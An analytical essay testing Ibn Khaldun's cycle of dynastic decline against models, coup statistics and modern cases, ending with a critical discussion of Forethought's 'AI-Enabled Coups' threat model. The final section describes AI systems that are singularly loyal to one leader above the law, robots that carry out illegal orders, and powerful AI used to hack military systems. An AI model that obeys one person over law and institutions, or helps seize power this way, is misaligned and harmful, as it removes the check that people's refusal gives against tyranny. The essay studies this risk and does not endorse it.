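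This supports what Ibn Khaldun says about rulers who replace their own people, since rulers who made themselves independent of local support did not become more secure. It also fits Kennedy's view that the Abbasids' real loss was their connections in the provinces. But there are several reasons to doubt that slave armies caused the gap.

European succession rules were also changing. In *Delivering Stability*, Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) found that European monarchies in which the eldest son inherited had fewer depositions. A clear heir gives courtiers someone to stay loyal to, and an heir who expects the throne has less reason to seize it. Longer reigns in Europe may therefore owe as much to inheritance rules as to feudal armies.

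Crone argued that the caliphs turned to slaves and foreigners because most of their subjects did not accept them as legitimate. If she is right, weak legitimacy could have led to both the slave armies and the short reigns, rather than the armies shortening the reigns.

Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg's *Here today, gone tomorrow* found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, so only about one in sixteen would have lasted forty years. China did not rely on imported slave soldiers as Egypt did, so rulers could evidently have short reigns without them. This weakens the other half of Blaydes and Chaney's argument less, because imperial China also lacked a European-style feudal nobility for most of that time, and Europe may have been the unusual case.

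Reign lengths are a poor test of the cycle as a whole, because a dynasty can survive many depositions if each new ruler comes from the same family. The Mamluk state survived depositions even when the new ruler came from a different family.

### Turchin's equations

To test whether lost solidarity causes decline, someone first has to say how fast solidarity should change and what should follow. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to mathematical history, did this in *Historical Dynamics* (2003). His model has two equations, which Cheon and Poghosyan, in *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires*, write as follows:

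$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cSA\left(1-\frac{A}{h}\right) - a$$

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = r\left(1-\frac{A}{2b}\right)S(1-S)$$

- *A* is the size of the state, which can stand for its territory or its population.
- *S* is its asabiyya, or group solidarity, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *c* sets how quickly solidarity produces growth.
- *h* is the size at which the state can grow no further.
- *a* is a steady loss that the state must make up every year, for example to pressure from its neighbours.
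- *r* sets how quickly solidarity changes.
- *2b* is the critical size. Below it solidarity grows, and above it solidarity shrinks.

Turchin explains the critical size by arguing that people have to co-operate to survive on a hostile frontier but not in a safe interior. As a state expands, more of its people live far from any frontier, so its average solidarity falls.

The following example uses invented values. Suppose a state could never exceed 100 provinces (*h* = 100), its critical size is 40 provinces (*2b* = 40), and it loses one province a year to its neighbours (*a* = 1). Let *c* be 0.2 and *r* be 0.02, and let the state start with 20 provinces and a solidarity of 0.5. In the first year it gains 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 × 0.8 = 1.6 provinces and loses one, so it grows by 0.6. Repeating the calculation through time gives roughly this history:

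| Year | Provinces | Solidarity | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.50 | Both are rising |
| 20 | 42 | 0.53 | The state has passed its critical size, and solidarity begins to fall |
| 70 | 82 | 0.34 | Territory peaks |
| 120 | 72 | 0.17 | Both are falling |
| 190 | 41 | 0.10 | Solidarity is about to recover |
| 250 | 2 | 0.15 | The recovery has come too late |

Solidarity peaks about fifty years before territory does, which matches Ibn Khaldun's observation that a dynasty looks its best after the damage has begun. Once solidarity drops below 0.2, shortly after year 100 in this example, no size of state could make up the yearly loss, and a long decline follows. The 250-year span has no historical meaning, since different values would change it.

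Turchin's mechanism is much simpler than Ibn Khaldun's. Turchin's equations contain no ruler, and nobody in them hires clients, raises taxes or grows up in luxury. Solidarity falls only because the state is big. A king who kept all his kinsmen in office and lived simply would decline on the same schedule as one who did neither. The equations keep the link between solidarity and conquest but leave out Ibn Khaldun's account of how rulers lose solidarity.

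The pair of equations also produces only a single rise and fall. To get repeated cycles, Turchin had to put many states on a map and let them compete, which is close to Ibn Khaldun's idea that a new group replaces the old one. Cheon and Poghosyan say the resulting patterns could be made to resemble real historical data "with proper tuning of parameters". Such a resemblance is weak evidence for the model, because a modeller who can adjust enough parameters can match almost any history.

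Turchin's more convincing evidence is about where states begin. He compared regions of Europe and found that large states tended to start near frontiers between very different peoples, such as those of different religions. His theory predicted this, and the data could have shown otherwise. But he relied on where frontier people lived to infer that they had more solidarity, and did not measure solidarity separately in rising or declining states. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether solidarity fell before the territory did, as the equations require.

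### Decline from other causes

Cheon and Poghosyan thought it unlikely that a state left to itself could rise only once, so they added a third quantity, "metaasabiya", which stands for cultural assets such as religion, science and art. Like ordinary solidarity, it can support a state's growth. It needs some solidarity to develop, but it can keep growing in states too large for solidarity to grow. In their simulations, a state may decline as its initial solidarity fades, then rise again with the support of its culture.

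In Cheon and Poghosyan's model, a state's fate depends heavily on its initial size. All else equal, a state that began at about a quarter of its maximum size rose and fell once, while one that began at about two fifths became permanently stable. They compare the lasting states to ancient Egypt and Byzantium, but only by general resemblance. The model is still useful because it expresses mathematically Ibn Khaldun's claim, in chapter 3, section 2, that an established dynasty can dispense with the solidarity that created it.

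A model from August 2026 needs no solidarity at all. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, assume that the work of administering an empire grows exponentially until it outweighs the gains from expansion. They call this burden the "chronophage", or time-eater. Their equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1-e^{\alpha t}\right)$$

where *x* is territory as a share of its maximum, *r* is the rate of expansion, *α* is the rate at which the burden grows, and *t* is the time since the empire's peak. Before the peak *t* is negative, so the bracket is positive and the empire grows. After it the bracket is negative and the empire shrinks.

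Roman and colleagues fitted this curve to fourteen empires. In the best fit for Britain, the burden grows by about 7% a year. The Colonial Service expanded at about that pace, from around 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

The result for the early caliphate is much less plausible, which matters because the caliphate is one of Ibn Khaldun's main examples. The fitted burden grows by only 0.05% a year, or about 11% between the peak in 747 and the end of the data in 945, yet on the fitted curve the caliphate loses 98% of its territory in that time. It is hard to believe that so small an increase broke up the empire. Although the curve has the right shape, it is not evidence of what caused the decline.

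The choice of cases also makes the fit look better than it is, because the model describes one rise and one fall, and the empires were chosen for having that pattern. Roman and colleagues limited the model to empires with one sustained expansion under one set of rules, and excluded Rome, Byzantium, the Ottomans, Ming China and the Safavids. They also smoothed some abrupt losses, including a fall in recorded Mongol territory from 24 million square kilometres to 11 million in a single year.

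The model in Lawson and Oak's *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (2018) more closely resembles Ibn Khaldun's account of the ruler who claims all the glory. In each round, several factions choose between co-operating and rebelling. Those that co-operate pool their resources and divide them according to power, so the powerful get steadily stronger. Rebelling carries a penalty, but it increases a faction's power and leaves less for those still co-operating. When enough factions are close to rebelling, one rebellion leads the next faction to rebel, and the state collapses suddenly. Power is then more evenly spread, factions benefit from co-operating again, and the cycle restarts.

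Lawson and Oak's model implies that a state is least stable when its leader is at the height of his power, as Ibn Khaldun also thought. But the factions in the model have no affection for one another to lose, and each one calculates what it will receive. Lawson and Oak found that the pattern often survives changes in their assumptions, but they did not fit the model to historical data.

Several different mechanisms can therefore produce the same rise and fall. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible reasons why states age, and the last two overlap with Ibn Khaldun's chapters on injustice and taxation. Solidarity is not on their list. The difference matters for a ruler with AI enforcers. If states decline because rulers run out of people who will fight for them, such machines might stop the decline. If the cause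 is exhausted land, they would not. (This is an inference; none of these models includes machines.)

### How far the theory reaches

Scholars of the *Muqaddimah* disagree about whether the cycle should be tested on China or Rome at all. Yves Lacoste, a French geographer, read the book in the 1960s as an analysis of medieval North Africa, where tribes remained powerful and no merchant class grew strong enough to replace them. Aziz al-Azmeh, a historian of Arabic thought, objected in the 1980s to treating Ibn Khaldun as an early sociologist, and argued that his concepts belong to the historical writing and learning of his time. Robert Irwin, in a 2018 biography, presents him as a deeply religious medieval thinker whom modern admirers portray as too much like themselves.

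Ibn Khaldun's own account gives these critics some support. He says that he based his history on the Arabs and the Berbers, the two peoples of the Maghrib, or north-west Africa. He also makes an exception for Egypt, which is large enough to limit the theory.

Alatas takes the opposite view and wants sociologists to build a "neo-Khaldunian" theory for other periods and places. He argues that textbooks treat Marx, Weber and Durkheim as sources of universal theory but mention Ibn Khaldun only as a historical curiosity. The complaint is fair, since sociologists apply Weber's ideas outside Germany. But unequal treatment does not show that Ibn Khaldun's theory works elsewhere, and Alatas himself says that scholars have rarely applied it to historical cases.

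A few people did try to apply Ibn Khaldun's theory to particular cases. In 1934 the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset used it to explain why Melilla, a Spanish town on the African coast, had stayed shut inside its walls for centuries, surrounded by hostile countryside. He suggested that the theory could also explain the rise of the Wahhabi movement in Arabia. Alatas agrees, but rejects what Ortega says about Islam.

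Friedrich Engels described a very similar cycle without naming Ibn Khaldun. In the passage Alatas quotes, poor Bedouins overthrow rich and lax townsmen in the name of religion, and "in a hundred years" they are as lax as the people they replaced. Engels adds that each revolt leaves the old economic conditions untouched, so the conflict returns. On this account, the cycle lasts only as long as armed, poor tribes live beside rich towns. That condition seems a better limit on the theory than a date or a border, because anyone can check whether it holds.

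Ibn Khaldun's own history is little help in testing his cycle. Critics have long complained that he never applied his theory in the volumes that follow the *Muqaddimah*. Talbi thought it unreasonable to expect one man to write a universal history to that standard. Alatas replies that Ibn Khaldun promised only to arrange the facts according to his theory, and did so. But Alatas concedes that there are gaps, such as in the account of the Ziyadids of Yemen. After several rulers from the founding family, a child inherited the throne, and African freedmen governed until the dynasty ended in the early eleventh century. This closely fits the theory's pattern of clients taking over from a weak heir, yet Ibn Khaldun does not explain what solidarity the family had or how they lost it.

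Evidence from other continents also makes the theory harder to extend. Scheffer and colleagues found that states aged in the early Americas too, where there were no camel nomads to overthrow weakened rulers. The more widespread the pattern is, the less likely tribal solidarity is to explain it. A defender can reply that solidarity means any bond that makes people willing to fight for one another, and that conquerors in the Americas had it too. That may be true, but someone would still need to measure the bond in states outside Ibn Khaldun's world and show that it weakened before the states did.

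## How far rulers still depend on human enforcers

Solidarity is hard to measure, but counting who removes rulers is much easier. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 in ways their constitutions did not provide for, and could establish what had happened to 303 of them.

| How the dictator lost power | Leaders | Share |
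|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik found that coups removed two thirds of the dictators he counted, but he left out those who died naturally or left office by the rules. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) attributes nearly 9% of all changes of leader between 1919 and 2004 to coups. Still, when a dictator is overthrown, it is far more likely to be by his own officers and ministers than by a crowd or an invader.

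This supports Ibn Khaldun's account of life inside a dynasty, where kinsmen, viziers and guards are best placed to take power. It is much weaker evidence for his cycle as a whole, because a coup often replaces one general with another and leaves the regime in place, as happened repeatedly in Mamluk Egypt.

### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers face a guardianship dilemma because they can't do without armed forces, and a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists have usually concluded that foreign threats make coups more likely, because a threatened ruler has to build a bigger army. McMahon and Slantchev disagree, because a general who seizes power then has to face the same foreign threat himself.

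In their model, a ruler gives a general an army of strength *m*. The general can stay loyal or attack the ruler's own defences, which have a strength of 1. If he is still in command afterwards, he has to face an enemy of strength *T*. When commanders are equally competent, a force of strength *m* beats one of strength *x* with probability *m*/(*m* + *x*). The general therefore compares these two values:

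$$\text{Loyalty} = b\cdot\frac{m}{m+T}$$

$$\text{Coup} = \frac{m}{m+1}\cdot\frac{m}{m+T} - c$$

Here *b* is the value the general places on his present position, on a scale where ruling is 1 and death or prison is 0, and *c* is what he loses by attempting a coup, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose, as an invented example, that the army has a strength of 4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1.

| Strength of the enemy | Chance of beating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
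|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 33% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The general rebels against the ruler when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when it is strong, because a strong enemy would probably take whatever he had seized. A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can choose the size of the army and the general's rewards accordingly. He can misjudge both when the general knows more about the enemy than he does. If the ruler arms against an enemy of strength 12 and the general knows that its real strength is 1, the general gains from a coup. If the ruler underestimates the enemy, the army is loyal but too weak to save him.

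The killings of the Egyptian sultans Turan Shah and Qutuz fit this reasoning well, though the comparison is an inference. Each killing came soon after the mamluks defeated the enemy that had made a coup dangerous.

In the model, every general would like to rule, much as Ibn Khaldun assumed of a king's relatives. The general also has only two choices. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out a third, which is to be disloyal by failing to resist an uprising or a rebellion. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers may see little reason to save the ruler. Paine argues that such an army stays loyal only against a radical movement that threatens everyone in the elite.

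### Coup-proofing and its costs

Coup-proofing means the steps a regime takes to prevent a military coup. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied it in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, in a region where officers had attempted 55 coups in Arab states between 1949 and 1980 and succeeded in half of them. He found five common elements:

- Rulers put people with family, ethnic or religious ties to them in the posts that matter most in a coup.
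- They build a second army alongside the regular one.
- They set up several security agencies that watch the army and one another.
- They encourage technical skill in the regular army.
- They find the money for all this.

Most of the list would have been familiar to a medieval caliph. Ibn Khaldun thought a king would replace his kin with outsiders, but modern rulers use both together. Saddam Hussein filled key posts in Iraq with men from his home town of Tikrit and married two of his daughters to important officials. The marriages did not secure the officials' loyalty, as both men later defected and were murdered after they returned. Saddam also enlarged the Republican Guard, a second army alongside the regular one, from one brigade to about seven during the war with Iran. Even in 1980, when he needed the Guard's original brigade at the front, he sent one of its units back to protect the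 capital.

Quinlivan also worked out how many loyal people a ruler needs, which is Ibn Khaldun's argument about numbers with modern data. A peaceful country may need little more than two police officers per 1,000 people, while Northern Ireland needed about 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 during its conflict. Syria's ruling family came from the Alawites, a religious minority that made up 12% of the population. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4% of Syrians, so if every Alawite man of that age joined, they could supply 13.7 men per 1,000 Syrians. Including men in their forties raises the figure to 18.4, still below Northern Ireland's level.

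Large armies are harder still. A community needs more than 70,000 members to fill a division of 10,000 men, even if it sends every man aged 20 to 39. Saddam's own tribe was about 0.1% of Iraq's population, or roughly 22,000 people, so it could not have filled a third of a division. He had to recruit people he trusted less, so he needed others to watch them.

De Bruin's research on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, summarised in *6+1 Questions* (2021), found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who balance the army with other forces. Her earlier article, *Preventing Coups d’état*, explains that the extra forces work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist the plotters. But these rulers do not face fewer coup attempts, and an attempt becomes more likely in the year after they create a new force, because the army resents its rival. A failed coup is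 also more likely to become a civil war when several armed forces take part. The Ottoman sultans Osman II and Selim III both faced revolts by soldiers who feared being replaced.

*The Myth of Coup-proofing* uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. It finds that coups became rarer and careful rulers gained time in office, but the underlying risk of a coup stayed high. This evidence suggests that coup-proofing manages the guardianship dilemma without ending it, so rulers have to keep doing it.

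A ruler can also keep sharing power with the people who won it for him. Meng and Paine find in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels are usually very durable. During a long war the leader has to trust his commanders with real authority, and after the victory they believe his promises because they have dealt with him for years. Ibn Khaldun would have expected this trust among men who had faced danger together, but not expected it to last.

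### The Gulf families

The Persian Gulf monarchies are a larger problem for Ibn Khaldun. The political scientist Michael Herb, in *All in the Family* (1999), asked why some Middle Eastern monarchies survived the twentieth century while those of Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Iran fell. He answered that the survivors in the Gulf were mostly "dynastic monarchies", in which the ruler's relatives hold the main ministries and commands throughout the state. Egypt's 1923 constitution, by contrast, barred members of the royal family from serving as ministers.

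In the ruling families Herb describes, princes compete for the throne, but they can all lose everything if the family falls, so they usually settle their quarrels by sharing out offices. They can also remove a bad king without ending the monarchy, as the Saudi princes did in 1964 when they deposed King Saud in favour of his brother Faisal. A general outside the family finds it hard to organise a coup when princes command the soldiers and run the police.

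The Gulf monarchies provide a nearly direct test of Ibn Khaldun's claim that a ruler inevitably pushes his kinsmen away. Gulf rulers have mostly kept their kinsmen close, and their dynasties have lasted. Bahrain's ruling family took the islands in 1783 and has reigned for about twice the 120 years that Ibn Khaldun set as a dynasty's limit. He was probably right that solidarity within the ruling house protects a dynasty, but probably wrong that its rulers are bound to destroy that solidarity.

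The early history of Saudi Arabia gives Ibn Khaldun more support. Ibn Saud began his conquests with about sixty men, then relied heavily on the Ikhwan, religious warriors from the Bedouin tribes. Once he had a state, he needed quiet borders, but the Ikhwan wanted to keep raiding. They rebelled in 1929, and he crushed them. This matches Ibn Khaldun's second stage within a single reign, except that Ibn Saud kept his family and many of the tribes on his side. According to Quinlivan, the National Guard still recruited from those same tribes seventy years later. The government stationed the regular army near the frontiers and put the Guard's main garrisons between the army and the capital.

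The Gulf monarchies may also have survived because oil has let the families buy off much of the opposition and foreign powers have protected them. Iraq drove out Kuwait's ruling family in 1990, and the family returned only because an American-led coalition defeated the Iraqi army. Bahrain recruits many of its police and soldiers abroad, and when protests threatened its government in 2011, its neighbours sent troops and police to help. So even these families have needed outsiders, and Herb's theory may give the princes too much credit.

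Saudi Arabia has since become a better test. In 2017 Mohammed bin Salman replaced his cousin as crown prince, dismissed another cousin from command of the National Guard and detained him along with other princes. Ibn Khaldun describes almost exactly these steps, and both he and Herb would expect them to weaken the dynasty.

### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

About 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989 to protest against East Germany's ruling party, the SED. According to *9 October in Leipzig*, people in the city had heard rumours of tanks and an order to shoot. Some 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting for the marchers but withdrew without using force.

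Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* attributes the retreat in Leipzig to local officials. The police chief suggested it when he saw the size of the crowd. Erich Honecker, the party leader in Berlin, could not be reached by telephone, so the acting local party secretary revoked the order to intervene on his own authority. The forces pulled back at 6.35 p.m.

The historian Rainer Eckert put more weight on the police themselves, in an interview for Deutsche Welle's *Peaceful protest*. He said they had planned for 30,000 marchers and could have dealt with that many. They had expected to confront enemies of the state, but instead faced "their own families and colleagues and children", and did not want to shoot them.

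Eckert's explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it that evening. Using force required a decision from the party, officers to pass it on and men to carry it out. The attempt stopped with the local officials, before anyone learned whether the men at the railway station would fire. Those officials may have doubted that the men would, which would also be a form of dependence on enforcers.

Ibn Khaldun's remarks about the shame people feel when someone close to them is hurt explain this reluctance well, and al-Mu'tasim had isolated his guard at Samarra partly to prevent such ties. But the rest of the cycle fits East Germany badly. The country had no ruling family that had replaced its kin with hired strangers, and the crowd was not an armed group trying to take power. The regime also depended on a foreign army. Soviet troops had crushed an uprising for it in 1953, but they stayed in their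 barracks in 1989.

### Syria, December 2024

The fall of Bashar al-Assad looks much like the dynastic decline Ibn Khaldun describes in the *Muqaddimah*. The Alawites had been poor villagers in Syria's coastal mountains, and many became soldiers to escape poverty. Aris Roussinos, in an UnHerd essay written before Assad fell, says that at independence they supplied 65% of the army's non-commissioned officers. Rival groups of officers lost power in the coups that followed until the Alawites dominated the army, and in 1970 Hafez al-Assad, an Alawite general, took sole power. His son Bashar succeeded him in 2000, married into the Sunni urban middle class and presided over a new culture of consumption, which Roussinos compares to the decadent phase of the cycle.

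When civil war came, the Alawites rallied to Bashar, and tens of thousands of them died for him. By 2020 he had retaken the main cities, and the front lines had stopped moving. Then on 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo in two days and Damascus in less than two weeks, while most of the army went home.

Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* describes one conscript, Farhan al-Khouli, whose outpost should have had nine soldiers. It had three, because others had bribed their officers to let them leave, and his superiors did not trust one of the three with a gun. He earned about $40 a month and sometimes spent all of it on food, because people stole the army's rations before they arrived. When his commander called and told him to stand and fight, he switched his phone to airplane mode, changed his clothes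 and walked away. Reuters could not independently verify his story, but an Iraqi militia commander described a Syrian platoon of 30 men with only eight present.

Foreigners had been doing much of the serious fighting, and Iranian advisers and their allied militias ran a large part of the Syrian army's command structure. Many of the Iranians left in the spring of 2024 after Israeli air strikes, and most of the fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese group backed by Iran, went home in October to fight Israel. After that, the Syrian army's own headquarters barely functioned.

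The sources disagree about how far Assad's backers abandoned him. Carnegie Endowment's *Why Did Iran Allow Bashar al-Assad’s Downfall?* (2024) suggests that Tehran may have expected to profit from the instability that would follow. Middle East Eye's *How Syrian mutinies and betrayal sunk Iran's support for Assad* describes Iran hurrying to help while Syrian soldiers turned on their commanders. The details in Reuters fit the second account better, since outside help did arrive but was of little use without an army to work with. Russia bombed the advancing rebels, but no effective ground troops could follow up. Iraqi militias sent more fighters, who then found that their contacts with the Iranian advisers had been cut off.

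None of this fully explains why nobody defended Damascus. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, notes that the senior commanders first tried to form new defensive lines and then did nothing. He thinks Assad had broken an unspoken pact with the Alawites, who had fought for him and then watched inflation destroy their pay. The commanders may have given up when they realised Assad could no longer obtain foreign money or troops.

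Much of this fits Ibn Khaldun's account. The ruler impoverished the people he relied on and depended on foreign fighters, whose loyalty was to others. The challenger had a religious cause and a base in a province the regime had lost. He waited there for years until the government was obviously weak.

But Assad never replaced his own people as the theory requires. Alawites still filled the ranks, and his brother Maher commanded one of the most important divisions. Keeping kin in office, which Herb credits with saving the Gulf monarchies, did not save him. Sayigh even argues that recruiting so heavily from one community made the army vulnerable to whatever happened to that community. The regime also fell after only 54 years, in its second generation, and wars in Ukraine and Lebanon strongly influenced the timing.

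The collapse also fits poorly with Paine's argument. Alawite soldiers had good reason to fear Islamist rebels, and that threat should have kept them loyal. Perhaps it would have in a competent army, but soldiers who are hungry, outnumbered and without orders may decide that the ruler will fall whatever they do.

### Machines that watch

In all these cases, rulers needed people to watch their subjects, decide whom to act against and use force. Machines have taken over more of the watching than of the other two tasks.

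*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three other economists, found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after protests. Good weather usually brings more people out to protest, but it had less effect in places that had already bought the technology, which suggests that the cameras helped prevent protest. This does not show that cameras can prevent protest without police, since a person who stays home because of a camera is probably worried about the officer who might come afterwards. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and officers then tracked down participants and questioned them.

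*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition, particularly in years of unrest. A ruler can therefore buy this kind of surveillance abroad, much as the sultans of Egypt bought foreign boys to train as soldiers.

Police in London divide the work between software and people. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition cameras. The system produced about 2,000 matches with a list of wanted people, which led to 962 arrests. No human force could have compared that many faces with a list, but people wrote the list, walked up to each suspect and made the arrests.

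Iran has automated a little more. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities were using drones and facial recognition to enforce the compulsory headscarf. Police and approved members of the public could also use a phone app called Nazer to report cars carrying women without headscarves, and the system texted the owner a warning. A warning may be all a government needs for a minor offence. But when mass protests spread in January 2026, security forces fired on the crowds and killed thousands of people. Despite its extensive surveillance, the state still relied on men who were willing to shoot.

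### Machines that help decide

A person can formally approve a decision that a machine has mostly made. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

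If the officers' account is accurate, the approval was a very weak check on mistakes, but it still left a human who could refuse. That person matters to a ruler worried about loyalty, even if he spends only 20 seconds on each case, because he could stop approving altogether, as the party secretary did in Leipzig.

Police use similar tools at home. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* describes software from the company Palantir that combines government and commercial data about a person and sorts through tips. Such tools mainly reduce the need for clerks and informers. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full time and had well over 100,000 informants, and much of their work was opening letters, listening to calls and filing reports. A government that could automate most of that work would have to pay far fewer people and worry less about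 their loyalty.

### Drones and the use of force

The same article, an opinion piece, predicts that unmanned vehicles will be "cheap, effective, and loyal weapons against protestors". Its evidence includes Chinese investment in police robots and Ukraine's use of drones and ground vehicles against Russia.

Ukraine is the better guide to what machines can do. In February 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Most of these drones have a human pilot, who steers by video feed. Jamming often cuts the link just before impact, so engineers have added software that can guide the drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in March 2025 that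 such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position using drones and ground robots, without sending in infantry. The surviving Russians surrendered to the machines, and drones guided them to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them into custody. The brigade is not a neutral source, but even by its own account, people steered the robots and guarded the prisoners.

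Arrest is probably the hardest part of enforcement to automate. An officer has to find one person in a building, restrain him without killing him, search him and take him away. A drone can kill someone much more easily than it can arrest him. A ruler who relied on drones might become more violent than he intended, because he would have fewer mild ways to enforce an order.

### The people behind the machines

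People also have to supply and repair this equipment. A Ukrainian drone crew usually includes a pilot, a navigator and someone who prepares the explosives, supported by drivers, mechanics and workshops that keep changing the radios as the enemy learns to jam them. Ukraine's army is one of the most heavily automated in the world, but it still needs infantry to hold ground, and it has been short of people willing to stay at the front. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave.

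But these workers differ from the guards at Samarra. A mechanic in a workshop has little opportunity to kill the ruler, and a pilot several kilometres away does not see his neighbours' faces in the crowd. The pilot can still refuse or deliberately attack the wrong target. A small crew may also be harder to replace than a company of riflemen because its members have rarer skills. Automation at this level leaves the ruler dependent on a smaller, more technical group.

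Even partial automation could matter a great deal to a ruler with few loyal followers. On Quinlivan's figures, a regime that needs 20 men per 1,000 people and recruits every man aged 20 to 39 in its own group needs that group to be about 17.5% of the population. If cameras, software and drones let each man do the work of two, the regime would need only 10 men per 1,000, and a group of about 9% would be enough. (The doubling is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure.) Syria's Alawites would have been too few without the doubling but more than enough with it, provided they were willing to serve.

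International law does little to preserve the human role. American military policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each target. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without human control. A group of government experts has been drafting possible terms under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for a review conference due in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block a text, and no treaty on autonomous weapons was in force at the beginning of October 2026. The convention also applies only to armed conflict and excludes riots and similar disturbances, so even strict limits might not apply to a ruler who sent armed drones against a crowd in his own capital.

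## The argument that AI enforcers would remove the need for loyalty

Partial automation leaves a ruler dependent on fewer people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if he could do without them entirely. It was published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of very advanced AI. The report starts from the same observation as Ibn Khaldun, that no ruler can act alone, though it doesn't draw on his work. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, so all of them hold some power.

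Forethought argues that a leader could escape this dependence by replacing his staff with AI systems that are singularly loyal to him. A singularly loyal system obeys one person or a small group above the law and the institution it works for. Engineers might be able to build this obedience into the system, so the leader would not have to earn and keep its allegiance as he does with soldiers.

Set out as premises and a conclusion (the numbering is a reconstruction), the argument runs:

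1. A ruler needs others to carry out his orders.
2. People can refuse, so he has to win over enough of them and keep them.
3. AI systems will become able to do these people's work.
4. Engineers will be able to make such systems obey one person.
5. A leader will manage to put them into the army and the government on those terms.

**Conclusion:** That leader could take power and hold it without anyone else's loyalty.

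History strongly supports the claims about human helpers. The claim about what AI will be able to do is a forecast, and whether engineers can make a machine reliably obey one person is a separate technical question. The conclusion also assumes that people outside the army and government can't stop the ruler some other way, and Forethought only partly defends this assumption. It says AI workers could replace strikers, but a hostile population could also resist in other ways.

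*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that machines cannot be truly loyal, because AI systems can only simulate the honour and sacrifice that a strong state encourages in its people. It also argues that a state has no good way to punish such a system, and concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. The objection about honour does little to weaken Forethought's argument, which requires only obedience. The objection about punishment is stronger, because a ruler couldn't deter a machine with threats, and could retrain it or switch it off only if he noticed its disobedience in time.

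### The capabilities the argument assumes

Forethought describes AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. It would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, running public administration, persuading people and attacking computer networks. It could also control robots that fully replaced soldiers and manual workers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies, if each used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American works about 1,800.

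Robots are the more doubtful part of the argument. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it concedes that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. A government might therefore be able to replace its analysts and clerks long before it could replace the police officers who make arrests.

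Events since then fit this order. A later post, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, cites reports that the United States used Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, in its raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in Iran. In both cases the model helped human forces rather than replacing them. A forum post, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, connects Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, mainly with another danger in the 2025 report, that a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. The worry is that they could use its hacking skills to take over military systems. That is a route to power, but it doesn't show that anyone can yet build an obedient robot army.

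### How a leader might get obedient machines

Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in the army, and doesn't expect them to be slavishly loyal by default. But leaders have an interest in systems that put their orders first, and a war or another emergency may leave little time for scrutiny. It is also hard to specify what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal.

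In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't clearly specify which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

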